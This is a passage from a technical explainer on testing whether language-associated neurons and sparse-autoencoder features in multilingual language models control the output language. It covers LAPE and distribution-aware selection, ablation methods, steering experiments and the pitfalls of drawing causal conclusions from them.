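# Ablating and steering language-associated units in multilingual models: how to test what controls the output language

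## What ablation and steering are meant to show

The internal state of a multilingual language model contains units, single elements that researchers can change separately. Some of these units are active mostly on text in one language. Ablation removes the contribution of such units, while steering pushes the model's activations towards a chosen language as it generates text. Researchers use both methods to test whether the units control the output language or are only correlated with it.

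Suppose a model answers a Hindi question in Hindi, and recordings of its neurons on text in a dozen languages show that some fire almost only on Hindi. The recordings alone don't establish that these neurons make the model write Hindi. They may raise the chances of Hindi words, or they may respond to the Devanagari script of the question and have no part in choosing the language of the answer. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study such units in four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and call them language-associated. They select them with LAPE, a score that is low when a unit fires for few languages. We can't tell what a unit does from its name or its score.

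Ablation and steering are of practical interest because models sometimes answer in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues described this "language confusion" in 2024. As *OLA* (2026) summarizes their work, a model may ignore an explicit request to respond in Hindi, or answer a Hindi question in another language when no language was specified, and the error may affect a whole response or a single word. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke the problem and examined the points where a word piece from another language entered the pool of candidates. At these points, the wrong-language piece ranked first 56.74% of the time, but a piece in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. A small intervention in the right place might therefore be enough to correct the language.

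Explanations of model behaviour also rest on these tests. "These neurons control the output language" is a causal claim, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, found that such claims easily go beyond their evidence. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

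### The parts of a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. An answer is in Hindi because the model kept picking Hindi tokens, not because a separate step set the language.

The computation runs through a stack of layers, 16 of them in the small model Llama-3.2-1B. At each token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream, which in that model has 2,048 entries. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the running vector. With a rescaling step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer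 in this way:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Every contribution is added to the vector, so a researcher can subtract one or add something extra, then run the later layers on the altered vector.

The MLP block first expands its input into a much longer vector, a = σ(W₁h′ + b₁), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and then projects it back: MLP(h′) = W₂a + b₂. The entries of a are the MLP neurons. Each neuron has its own column in W₂, a fixed direction in the residual stream, and its activation determines how much of that direction the block adds. Setting one activation to zero therefore removes exactly one term from a sum. (Llama 3 models compute a with an extra gate, but the projection back works in the same way.)

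Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one attempt to avoid this problem, is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h as Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its standard training objective adds the rebuilding error to a penalty on the size of z. Each column of D is a direction, called an SAE feature. A feature that is active only on Hindi seems easier to interpret than a neuron that also responds to several other concepts. But the rebuilding is approximate, and Joshi and colleagues point out that different sparse decompositions can score about equally well, so finding a Hindi feature does not prove that the model computes with that direction.

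Many of the experiments measure effects in perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to the model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave each actual token. If the model gave every token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. The perplexity ratio divides the value after an intervention by the value before it, so a rise from 20 to 30 is a ratio of 1.5.

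### Correlation, decodability and use

People make three different claims about a "Hindi neuron", often together. The first is correlation, which means that the neuron is more active on Hindi than on other languages. The second is decodability, which means that a trained classifier, called a probe, can predict the language of the text from the activations. The third is use, which means that the model's choice of output language depends on the neuron, and this is the claim that matters for control. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which correlation and decodability are both associations that can be established by observation alone. Evidence of use requires changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the output.

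A neuron can be associated with a language without controlling the output language. In a hypothetical model with two neurons, neuron A is 1 when the question contains Devanagari letters and 0 otherwise, and neuron B is 1 when the conversation calls for a Hindi answer and 0 otherwise. In all the collected text, both neurons are 1 for Hindi questions and 0 for English questions. The last layer computes a score of 4B − 2, which does not depend on A. The model answers in Hindi if the score is positive and in English if it is negative.

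Neuron A correlates perfectly with Hindi, and a probe that uses only A classifies the language correctly every time. But setting A to zero on a Hindi question leaves the score at 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer is still in Hindi. Setting B to zero instead lowers the score to −2, and the answer comes out in English. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because A and B have identical values on all of them.

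In trained models too, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a result by Ravichander and colleagues (2021), in which probes reached high accuracy for properties that the model did not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had found and observed the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their finding as that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

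A poor probe score also does not rule out that a unit affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the positions covering the objects with those from another image changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. These are not language models, so the result carries over only as a warning.

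### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a set of units is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. For example, researchers can set the Hindi neurons to zero, or to a value that carries no information about the input, and see whether Hindi questions still get Hindi answers. Steering tests whether the set is sufficient, meaning that changing it alone produces the behaviour. Researchers can raise the same neurons on an English question and see whether the model answers in Hindi. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only that set is active. Steering does not meet this standard because the rest of the model keeps running and handles most of the sentence construction.

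Neither property implies the other. We can add a third neuron, C, to the invented model. C has the same value as B on every text, and the score depends on both.

| Rule for the score | Hindi question, B set to 0 | English question, B set to 1 | Neuron B is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B − 2 | answers in English | answers in Hindi | necessary and sufficient |
| 4 × (larger of B and C) − 2 | answers in Hindi | answers in Hindi | sufficient only |
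| 4 × (smaller of B and C) − 2 | answers in English | answers in English | necessary only |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these last two arrangements OR and AND circuits and warn that an experimenter who runs only one kind of test will miss components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general version of this point for a simplified model. In that model, the effects of inserting a component's activation and of ablating the component depend on different quantities, and neither effect limits the other without further assumptions.

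Real transformers contain OR-like arrangements, in which either of two components can produce an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which do little until a researcher disables the main head and then partly replace its effect. One study they cite found that the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weak evidence that the ablated unit does nothing.

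*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tests a direction in the residual stream that clearly separates two languages. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made the answers to English prompts almost entirely Chinese, with 99.4% of characters in Chinese script, against 2.7% for a random direction of equal size. On Chinese prompts, removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the Chinese share at its usual 89.0%, and only removal in the last layer reduced it, to 17.6%. Spanish, which shares its script with English, partly survived removal. Srivastav concludes that the model encodes language redundantly, so the direction is sufficient to control the output language but not strictly necessary.

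Both tests also depend on the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs, that steering suggests sufficiency in a context, and that both can create activations that ordinary text never produces. For example, setting a neuron to zero when its activation is normally near 3 puts the model in an unusual state, which may be enough to break it. Joshi and colleagues stress a further weakness of steering, which is that it shows that a direction can be used to control the output but not whether the model relies on that direction without intervention.

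### Which outcome changes

A language-associated unit could be necessary or sufficient for any of three things: which language the model writes, how well it writes that language, and how well it performs a task in it. A language-identification program measures the choice of language. Perplexity or a count of repeated phrases roughly measures the quality of the writing, and measuring task performance requires a benchmark with right and wrong answers. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), for example, counts wrong-language tokens, lines and responses, and scores the quality of the summaries separately.

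Steering can change the output language independently of the content and quality of the response. In one of Srivastav's examples, steering changed Llama-3.2-1B's refusal of a harmful request from Spanish to English, but the model still refused. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) similarly reports that steering reduced wrong-language output across 18 languages while largely preserving task performance. When Srivastav steered the last layer, the output reached a high share of the target language but then degenerated into repetitive loops. It would still have counted as a success if measured only by a language-identification score.

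A single measure can mislead. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) tested Qwen2 after a procedure that used only English data to try to make it forget certain facts. The model then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Scores that compared its answers with reference texts fell very low, as they would if the forgetting had worked, but an answer in the wrong language could not match the reference even if the fact in it was correct.

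Perplexity can make a model look better than it is. When Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of one set of Hindi-associated neurons in Llama-3.2-1B with its average on English text, the perplexity ratio was 0.31, apparently a threefold improvement. They attribute this to language switching, because the model's continuations were now in fluent English.

Negative results need the same care. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, set LAPE-selected neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and found almost no change on multiple-choice tests. Zeroing the English neurons moved accuracy on MMLU, a broad English exam, from 0.4579 to 0.4576, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.4249. They argue that activation does not imply functional necessity, and their results support this for these exams. But the model can pick the right option without writing a sentence in any language, so the scores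 don't show whether the neurons matter for choosing the output language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) presents this finding alongside a report that language-selective neurons are sufficient to steer the output language. The two findings are compatible, because neurons that are unnecessary for answering exam questions could still be sufficient to change the language the model writes in.

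## Selecting the units to test

Llama-3.1-8B has about 458,000 MLP neurons, far too many to ablate one by one for every language. Researchers therefore shortlist neurons based on how they behave on ordinary text in several languages, and ablate or steer only those. Le and Li's CRANE ranks neurons by their contribution to the output, but selecting them by activity alone is more common.

### Scoring neurons with LAPE

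LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score and applied it mainly to the LLaMA-2 and BLOOM models. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above zero. The firing rate p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fires. Dividing each rate by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

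LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A neuron's score ranges from zero, if it fires in only one language, to the logarithm of the number of languages, if it fires equally often in all of them.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Hindi tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of English, French and Chinese. The rates sum to 0.66, so the shares are 0.909 for Hindi and 0.030 for each of the others. Hindi contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.106 each, which gives about 0.40 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The maximum for four languages is ln 4, or 1.39.

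The division removes any information about how often the neuron fires. A neuron with rates of 0.006 for Hindi and 0.0002 for the others has the same shares and the same score of 0.40, but a handful of unusual words could produce such a pattern. Tang and colleagues therefore pool the firing rates of all neurons in all languages, take the 95th percentile, and discard any neuron that doesn't exceed it in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515, so the first neuron would pass and the second would not. The filter would also discard a neuron that fires on 45% of Hindi tokens and never in any other language, even though its score is a perfect zero.

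From the neurons that pass, Tang and colleagues keep those with the lowest scores, up to 1% of the model's neurons. A selected neuron belongs to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the threshold, so it can belong to several. In LLaMA-2 70B, they selected about 23,000 neurons. The counts per language add up to 34,527, or about 1.5 languages per neuron. English had 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training data.

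### Adapting the score to SAE features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to SAE features as SAE-LAPE. The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, tested on 15 languages, with an SAE for the MLP output of each of its 16 layers. Each SAE has 131,072 features and keeps at most 32 of them active on any token, so an average feature is active on about one token in 4,000. The 95th percentile of the activity rates was 0.0007, so a filter at that level would remove almost nothing.

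They replaced it with two fixed requirements. In at least one language, a feature must be active in at least 98% of the examples and on more than 10% of the tokens. The first requirement removes features that respond only to a particular topic or phrase, and the second removes those that are active only once or twice per text.

A further rule assigns a feature to every language in which its activation rate reaches a set fraction of its highest rate in any language. The feature counts as language-specific if only one language qualifies. Andrylie and colleagues set the fraction at 50%, whereas Verma and colleagues use 80%. The higher fraction makes it easier for a feature to count as specific, which matters for related languages. For example, if a feature is active on 30% of Hindi tokens and 20% of Marathi tokens, its Marathi rate is 67% of its Hindi rate, so it belongs to both languages under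 the 50% rule but only to Hindi under the 80% rule.

Andrylie and colleagues used the 50% rule to find 540 language-specific features among about two million, and 503 that several languages share. They had another language model describe each language-specific feature from the texts that activated it most. One "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings common in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Activity rates can miss such cases because they measure how often a feature is active, not how strongly.

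The available features also depend on the SAE's training text, which was mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Andrylie and colleagues speculate that, because the training data contained so much English, the SAEs learned narrower English features that don't always meet the 10% requirement.

### Where the selected units lie

In LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found that the number of selected neurons per layer was highest near the start, low through much of the middle and higher again at the end. The second layer held about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 held about 100 each, and the last four held more than 1,000 each. They also compared the model's representations of the same text in different languages, layer by layer. The similarity rose quickly, peaked and then gradually fell, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. On their account, the early layers convert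 each language into a shared form and the late layers convert it back into the words of a particular language.

The early peak is much weaker in some newer models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages and found most of the selected neurons in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the first half. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the selection on the same model with seven languages. Its counts look closer to those of Gurgurov and colleagues than to the U shape the paper describes. Only 420 of the 4,587 neurons (9%) are in the first 16 layers, and 3,077 (67%) are in the last eight. In the same paper, the smaller SmolLM3-3B does show a U, with 491 neurons in the first five layers, 157 in the next 14 and the rest after that. The late group appears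 in all of these models, but whether there is a sizeable early group seems to depend on the model.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Andrylie and colleagues found most of the single-language sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the middle to late layers, and those shared by nine or more languages in the early to middle layers.

### What firing rates leave out

LAPE classifies every activation as either active or inactive. In Llama 3 models, each entry of the MLP's hidden vector is the product of two numbers, and LAPE uses only the first, the gate value. This value is the output of the SiLU function, which turns negative inputs into small negative outputs. LAPE counts a negative gate value as inactive, even though it still multiplies the second number and changes the residual stream.

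LAPE therefore misses neurons that fire often in every language but one. Suppose a neuron fires on 2% of English tokens and on 60% of Hindi, French and Chinese tokens. It separates English from the other languages just as well as the earlier neuron separates Hindi, but its entropy is 1.15, close to the maximum of 1.39, so LAPE cannot select it. LAPE also misses a neuron that is positive on every token but much larger in one language, because its firing rate is 1 in every language.

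*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes a selection rule that uses the whole range of activations. For each neuron, the procedure builds a histogram of its gate values in each language, from 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language. It then computes the overlap between every pair of languages:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For each neuron, the procedure splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between languages in different groups is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set. The neuron is selected if this largest overlap is below a threshold, set at the 1st percentile of these values in the model. For Llama-3.1-8B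 the threshold was 0.40, which gave 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. Only 989 of the single-language neurons were also among the 4,587 that LAPE selected.

The selection changed most for English. The new rule selected 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61 under LAPE. Across three models, 63–72% of the English neurons had a negative mean activation on English text, compared with 0–9% for the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons' average activation was 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Most of them therefore have low activation on English and higher activation on other languages. The small number of English neurons that Tang and colleagues found may be partly a result of the LAPE score.

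#### Damage per neuron

To compare the two rules, the paper replaced each selected neuron's activation with its mean on the other languages and measured the rise in the average negative log-probability per token on the target language. A rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity. For each language, the paper divided the rise by the number of neurons, then averaged the results over the seven languages. This average was 4.9 times as high for the new rule as for LAPE on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as high on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. For English on Wikipedia, the rise was 1.47 with the new rule's neurons and 0.004 with LAPE's.

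The rule selects each neuron for its gap between languages, and the replacement moves the neuron by exactly that gap, so a large effect might come from the size of the move alone. The paper tested this by moving random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which did about 1% as much damage.

The advantage over LAPE is less secure because it depends on the intervention and the model. When the researchers set the neurons to zero instead of replacing their values with the mean, the rise for English fell from 1.47 to 0.011. These neurons are already close to zero on English text, so zeroing them changes very little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect also fell for Spanish, from 1.84 to 0.17, and for French, from 1.21 to 0.30, although the paper presents English as the exception. Repeating the per-neuron calculation with the paper's zeroing results gives a ratio of about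 2.4 instead of 4.9. In Qwen3-4B, even with replacement by the mean, LAPE's neurons did more total damage than the new selection in four of the seven languages.

#### The steering test

The paper then split the English neurons into two groups by the sign of their mean activation on English text, and used each group to switch the output language. The intervention set the original language's neurons to their mean activation on other languages, and the desired language's neurons to their mean activation on that language. A language-identification program checked the result on 400 samples per language.

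| Neurons used for English | English to another language | Another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (61) | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Positive mean (68) | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Negative mean (all) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Negative mean (top 68) | 0.76 | 0.43 |

*Share of outputs in the desired language, averaged over six languages.*

The negative-mean neurons moved the output away from English, while the others mostly did not, even when the sets were the same size. This is good evidence that LAPE missed neurons that matter for controlling the output language. The high scores for switching into English are weaker evidence, since *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* notes that these models often default to English anyway.

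For switching into Chinese, the new single-language neurons did worse than LAPE's in all three models tested, for example 0.14 against 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B. They did better than LAPE's only after the researchers added the neurons for groups of languages. The two methods also differed in how the neurons were changed, not just in which were chosen, because the researchers zeroed LAPE's neurons for the original language but replaced the values of their own with the mean.

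### Dependence on the languages compared

Both rules compare languages with one another, so "specific to Hindi" means specific relative to the other languages in the test. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that there is no absolute threshold for calling a neuron language-related when the text is in only one language.

Suppose we add Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, to the earlier example. If the neuron that fires on 60% of Hindi tokens also fires on 55% of Marathi tokens, its entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.91. It may well drop out of the lowest 1%, although the model hasn't changed. Removing Marathi lowers the entropy again, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari, or to something else the two languages share, is mistaken for a Hindi neuron.

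Related languages share many neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B associated with both Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. If Swedish had been the only Germanic language in the comparison, many of these would probably have looked specific to Swedish.

Chinese shows the same dependence under the distribution-aware rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and replacing their activations did almost no damage. It assigned another 232 to Chinese and Japanese together, and replacing those raised the negative log-probability by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The activations of these 232 neurons on Chinese text overlap little with their activations on the other five languages. If we removed Japanese from the comparison,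 they would still pass the same threshold, and the rule would generally label them Chinese. The count of 27 therefore depends partly on including Japanese.

Because LAPE selects a fixed quota, the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, it produces a full list from any model, however weak the model's language preferences. The same paper's LAPE lists contain exactly 4,587 neurons both for Llama-3.1-8B and for Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. Adding languages to the test doesn't lengthen the list, so a language with many low-entropy neurons can push those of other languages off it. In the 21-language test by Gurgurov and colleagues, Tibetan alone had 1,492 neurons, more than twice as many as Chinese.

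### Choices to record

Published selections differ in almost every setting, which makes their counts hard to compare.

| Selection | Languages | Text per language | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 7 (6 for BLOOM) | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | Lowest 1% of entropy, with the 95th-percentile filter |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 21 | 500 MB of web text and Wikipedia | Lowest 1% to 5% of entropy, with the same filter |
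| Andrylie and colleagues | 15 | 40,000 to 120,000 tokens from three datasets | 98% of examples and 10% of tokens; no other language at half the highest rate |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | 7 | 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia | Overlap between language groups in the lowest 1% |

Testers should record thresholds as numbers as well as percentiles, since the 95th percentile was a firing rate of 0.515 in one case and 0.0007 in another. They should also record the type of SAE. When Verma and colleagues moved from Llama to Gemma models, the new SAEs had no fixed limit on the number of active features, so the team counted only the 200 strongest on each token.

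The content of the text used to select units matters as well as its length. Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different subjects, so a neuron that responds to a subject can look like one that responds to a language. Translated sentences, such as those in FLORES, avoid this problem but provide a much smaller sample. The script also matters. Verma and colleagues obtained largely different units for the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters.

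Selection also depends on where in the MLP activity is measured. After the gate value is multiplied by the up-projection value, the product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates contain almost no information about language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by selecting units by the product instead of the gate value, while still intervening on the gate values. The ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others fell from 22.8 to 4.5 with LAPE, and from 273.7 to 193.9 with the distribution-aware rule.

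The tester should list the selected units by language and layer, and mark any that appear under more than one language. If a neuron is on both the Chinese and the Japanese list, ablating the "Chinese" neurons also removes part of the Japanese set. The tester also needs the layer counts for a matched random control, which should draw as many neurons from each layer as the selected set contains.

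## Ablating the selected units

A transformer has no null value for a component's output (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026), so to switch a unit off, the experimenter has to replace its output with another number that the later layers can use. The choice of number affects both how much damage the ablation does and what we can conclude from that damage.

### What to put in the unit's place

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on a text x, and D a collection of reference texts. In the last row of the table, h is the residual stream and d̂ is a direction in it, scaled to length 1.

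| Form of ablation | Replacement | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a(x) → 0 | Whether the output depends on the unit being active |
| Overall mean | a(x) → average of a over D | Whether the output depends on how the unit varies across D |
| Cross-language replacement | a(x) → average of a over texts in language m | Whether it matters that the unit has its usual value and not its value for language m |
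| Resampling | a(x) → a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | The same as the overall mean, but with values the unit really takes |
| Projection | h → h − d̂(d̂ᵀh) | Whether later layers use the part of h that lies along d̂ |

Zeroing is the easiest form of ablation to run because it needs no reference texts. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. Suppose a neuron's activation, a, is about 3 on every text in every language, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another unit, s, is 1 for Hindi questions and −1 for English ones. The last layer computes the score s + a − 3, and the model answers in Hindi if the score is positive and in English if it is negative. Because a stays near 3, the score is close to s, and the neuron has no influence on the choice of language.

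Setting a to zero on a Hindi question gives 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, so the answer comes out in English and the neuron looks necessary for Hindi. Replacing a with its mean gives 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, and the answer stays in Hindi. The neuron carries no information about the language. Zeroing it changed the answer because it moved the neuron 30 standard deviations from its usual value, producing a score that never occurs on ordinary text.

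Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or put it in a state that training never produced. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the unit's output with the constant that raises the loss least. They tested it on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, in a task where the model names the person who received something. For the median component, the loss added by the best constant was 11.1% of that added by zeroing, 17.7% of that added by resampling and 33.0% of that added by the mean. So most of the measured damage from those three methods came from the inserted values. These proportions may be quite different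 for language-associated neurons, because they come from whole heads and blocks on one English task.

Zeroing is probably milder for neurons selected by LAPE, because they seldom fire outside their own languages and are often near zero on other text. Zeroing the English neurons with negative means is so mild that we learn little from it, as the previous section described.

#### The choice of reference texts

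Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps whatever they have in common, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on Hindi and 0 on English, French and Chinese. If the reference texts are all in Hindi, the mean is 2 and the neuron keeps its full Hindi signal. If they contain equal amounts of all four languages, the mean is 0.5 and a quarter of the signal remains. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because the constant that does the least harm on Hindi text alone is likely to be near the neuron's usual Hindi value. Both methods therefore need reference texts in several languages.

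A mean of 0.5 may also be a value that the neuron rarely takes. Resampling avoids this by inserting a value recorded on a real text, but it can combine values that don't belong together. If the experimenter draws each neuron's value from a different text, one neuron may get a value from a Chinese text and its neighbour a value from a French one. Taking all the values from one text keeps them consistent, but they may then all indicate another language.

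Cross-language replacement deliberately gives the selected neurons the values they take in another language, so it is partly a form of steering. If a Hindi prompt then gets an English continuation, the cause could be either the loss of the Hindi values or the addition of the English ones. Zeroing the same neurons, or setting them to an overall mean, helps to separate the two. Verma and colleagues used cross-language replacement for the units they had sorted by script and zeroing for those they had sorted by word order, so the sizes of the two sets of effects are not directly comparable.

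#### How much the choice matters

Researchers disagree about how much the replacement value affects the result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing too aggressive, because a reduced model needed more of its original components to keep performing well. Its explanation is that all components read from the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones in later layers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the reverse in image classifiers, where zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean.

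*Through the Looking Glass* compared zero, mean and resampling ablation by removing the components that a prediction depended on. The results were within seven percentage points of each other, but all three methods broke the prediction quickly, which left little room for them to differ. The choice of method mattered much more in the opposite test, which kept only those components and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing also removed the components that worked against the prediction, which made the remaining set look more capable than it was.

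### Where and when to intervene

An experimenter can ablate units in one layer or in all layers at once. Ablating one layer at a time shows where the effect is largest, but it can miss a signal that more than one layer writes. If we project a Hindi direction out of the residual stream after layer 10, layer 11's output may add it back. This is one possible reason removing Srivastav's language direction had little effect before the last layer.

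Ablating the selected units in all layers at once prevents later layers from compensating, but the disturbances add up, and the experimenter can no longer tell which layer was responsible. The mean activations used as replacement values also become less suitable, because the experimenter measured them in the intact model, whereas a neuron in layer 20 now receives input that 19 altered layers have changed.

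A middle option is to ablate units in a group of layers. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) divides the model into layers for understanding the input, solving the task and generating the output. In its generation test, the paper switches off language-specific neurons in the generation layers only, and compares this with switching off random neurons in those layers or in the whole model.

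The other choice is whether to ablate the neurons during the prompt or during generation. Ablating the Hindi neurons only while the model processes the question tests whether it needs them to detect that the question is in Hindi. Ablating them only while it writes the answer tests whether it needs them to produce Hindi. The model computes the first answer token at the last position of the prompt, so an ablation that starts one step later leaves this token unchanged. If that token is a Hindi word, it makes further Hindi more likely. The model also normally stores the prompt's attention keys and values and reuses them at each step, so an ablation that starts after the prompt doesn't change them.

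Perplexity tests usually don't separate the ablation's effect on how the model processes context from its effect on how the model predicts tokens. The model processes a finished Hindi text with the ablation active throughout, and every token is both a prediction target and context for later tokens.

### Zeroing LAPE neurons

In the best-known early test, Tang and colleagues (2024) set the activations of each language's LAPE neurons to zero throughout the model and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They used only text from after September 2022 so that the models could not have seen it in training.

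In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases in perplexity were mostly in the language whose neurons were switched off. Four other ways of choosing the same share of neurons or weights gave less selective results. For example, choosing neurons by their average activation produced an "Indonesian" set that also harmed Spanish when switched off. In LLaMA-2 70B, switching off the French neurons raised French perplexity significantly as the share of neurons selected grew from 0 to 10%, and Spanish was the only other language that suffered much.

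They also had the 70B model answer general questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column below gives each language's average score over the five tests in which the team switched off another language's neurons.

| Language of the questions | No ablation | Random neurons | Its own neurons | Another language's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
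| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Every language's score dropped most when its own neurons were removed, by 1.39 points on average. Removing random neurons made almost no difference on average. Since each language has only about 5,000 to 6,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons, this is good evidence that the selected neurons matter.

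The evidence that each set affects only its own language is weaker. Removing another language's neurons lowered a language's score by 0.63 points on average, nearly half the drop from removing its own. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points, almost as much as removing the French neurons did (1.69). Some of this comes from neurons on more than one list, such as the roughly 25% that Chinese and Japanese share. Relatedness between languages does not explain all of it, though. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the French score by 1.00, slightly more than it lowered the Vietnamese score (0.96).

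### Projecting out SAE features

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to SAE features in the residual stream instead of neurons. It scores each feature by its mean activation in one language minus its average over nine others, using 100 translated sentences per language. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and between 0 and 2 on the rest, so its Chinese score is about 15.4. Unlike LAPE, this score depends on how strongly a feature activates, not only how often.

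The features respond to context as well as to single words. In sentences that switch language at the last word, a Spanish beginning made the Spanish feature more active on a French or Korean noun, and the feature for the noun's own language less active. Ablating features at that noun can therefore also remove information about the surrounding text.

In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Deng and colleagues projected the top two features for each language out of one layer at a time and measured the change in cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The loss rose much more in the language whose features were removed than in the others, though the size of the effect varied greatly between layers.

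Projection removes more than zeroing the feature's activation does, because the directions of SAE features overlap and h can have a component along d̂ even on a token where the feature is inactive. Like zeroing, projection can put the model in an unusual state, for example if h normally has a component of about 5 along d̂ in every language and projection reduces it to zero. Replacing the component with its average m, by computing h − d̂(d̂ᵀh − m), would avoid this.

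#### Features that do more together

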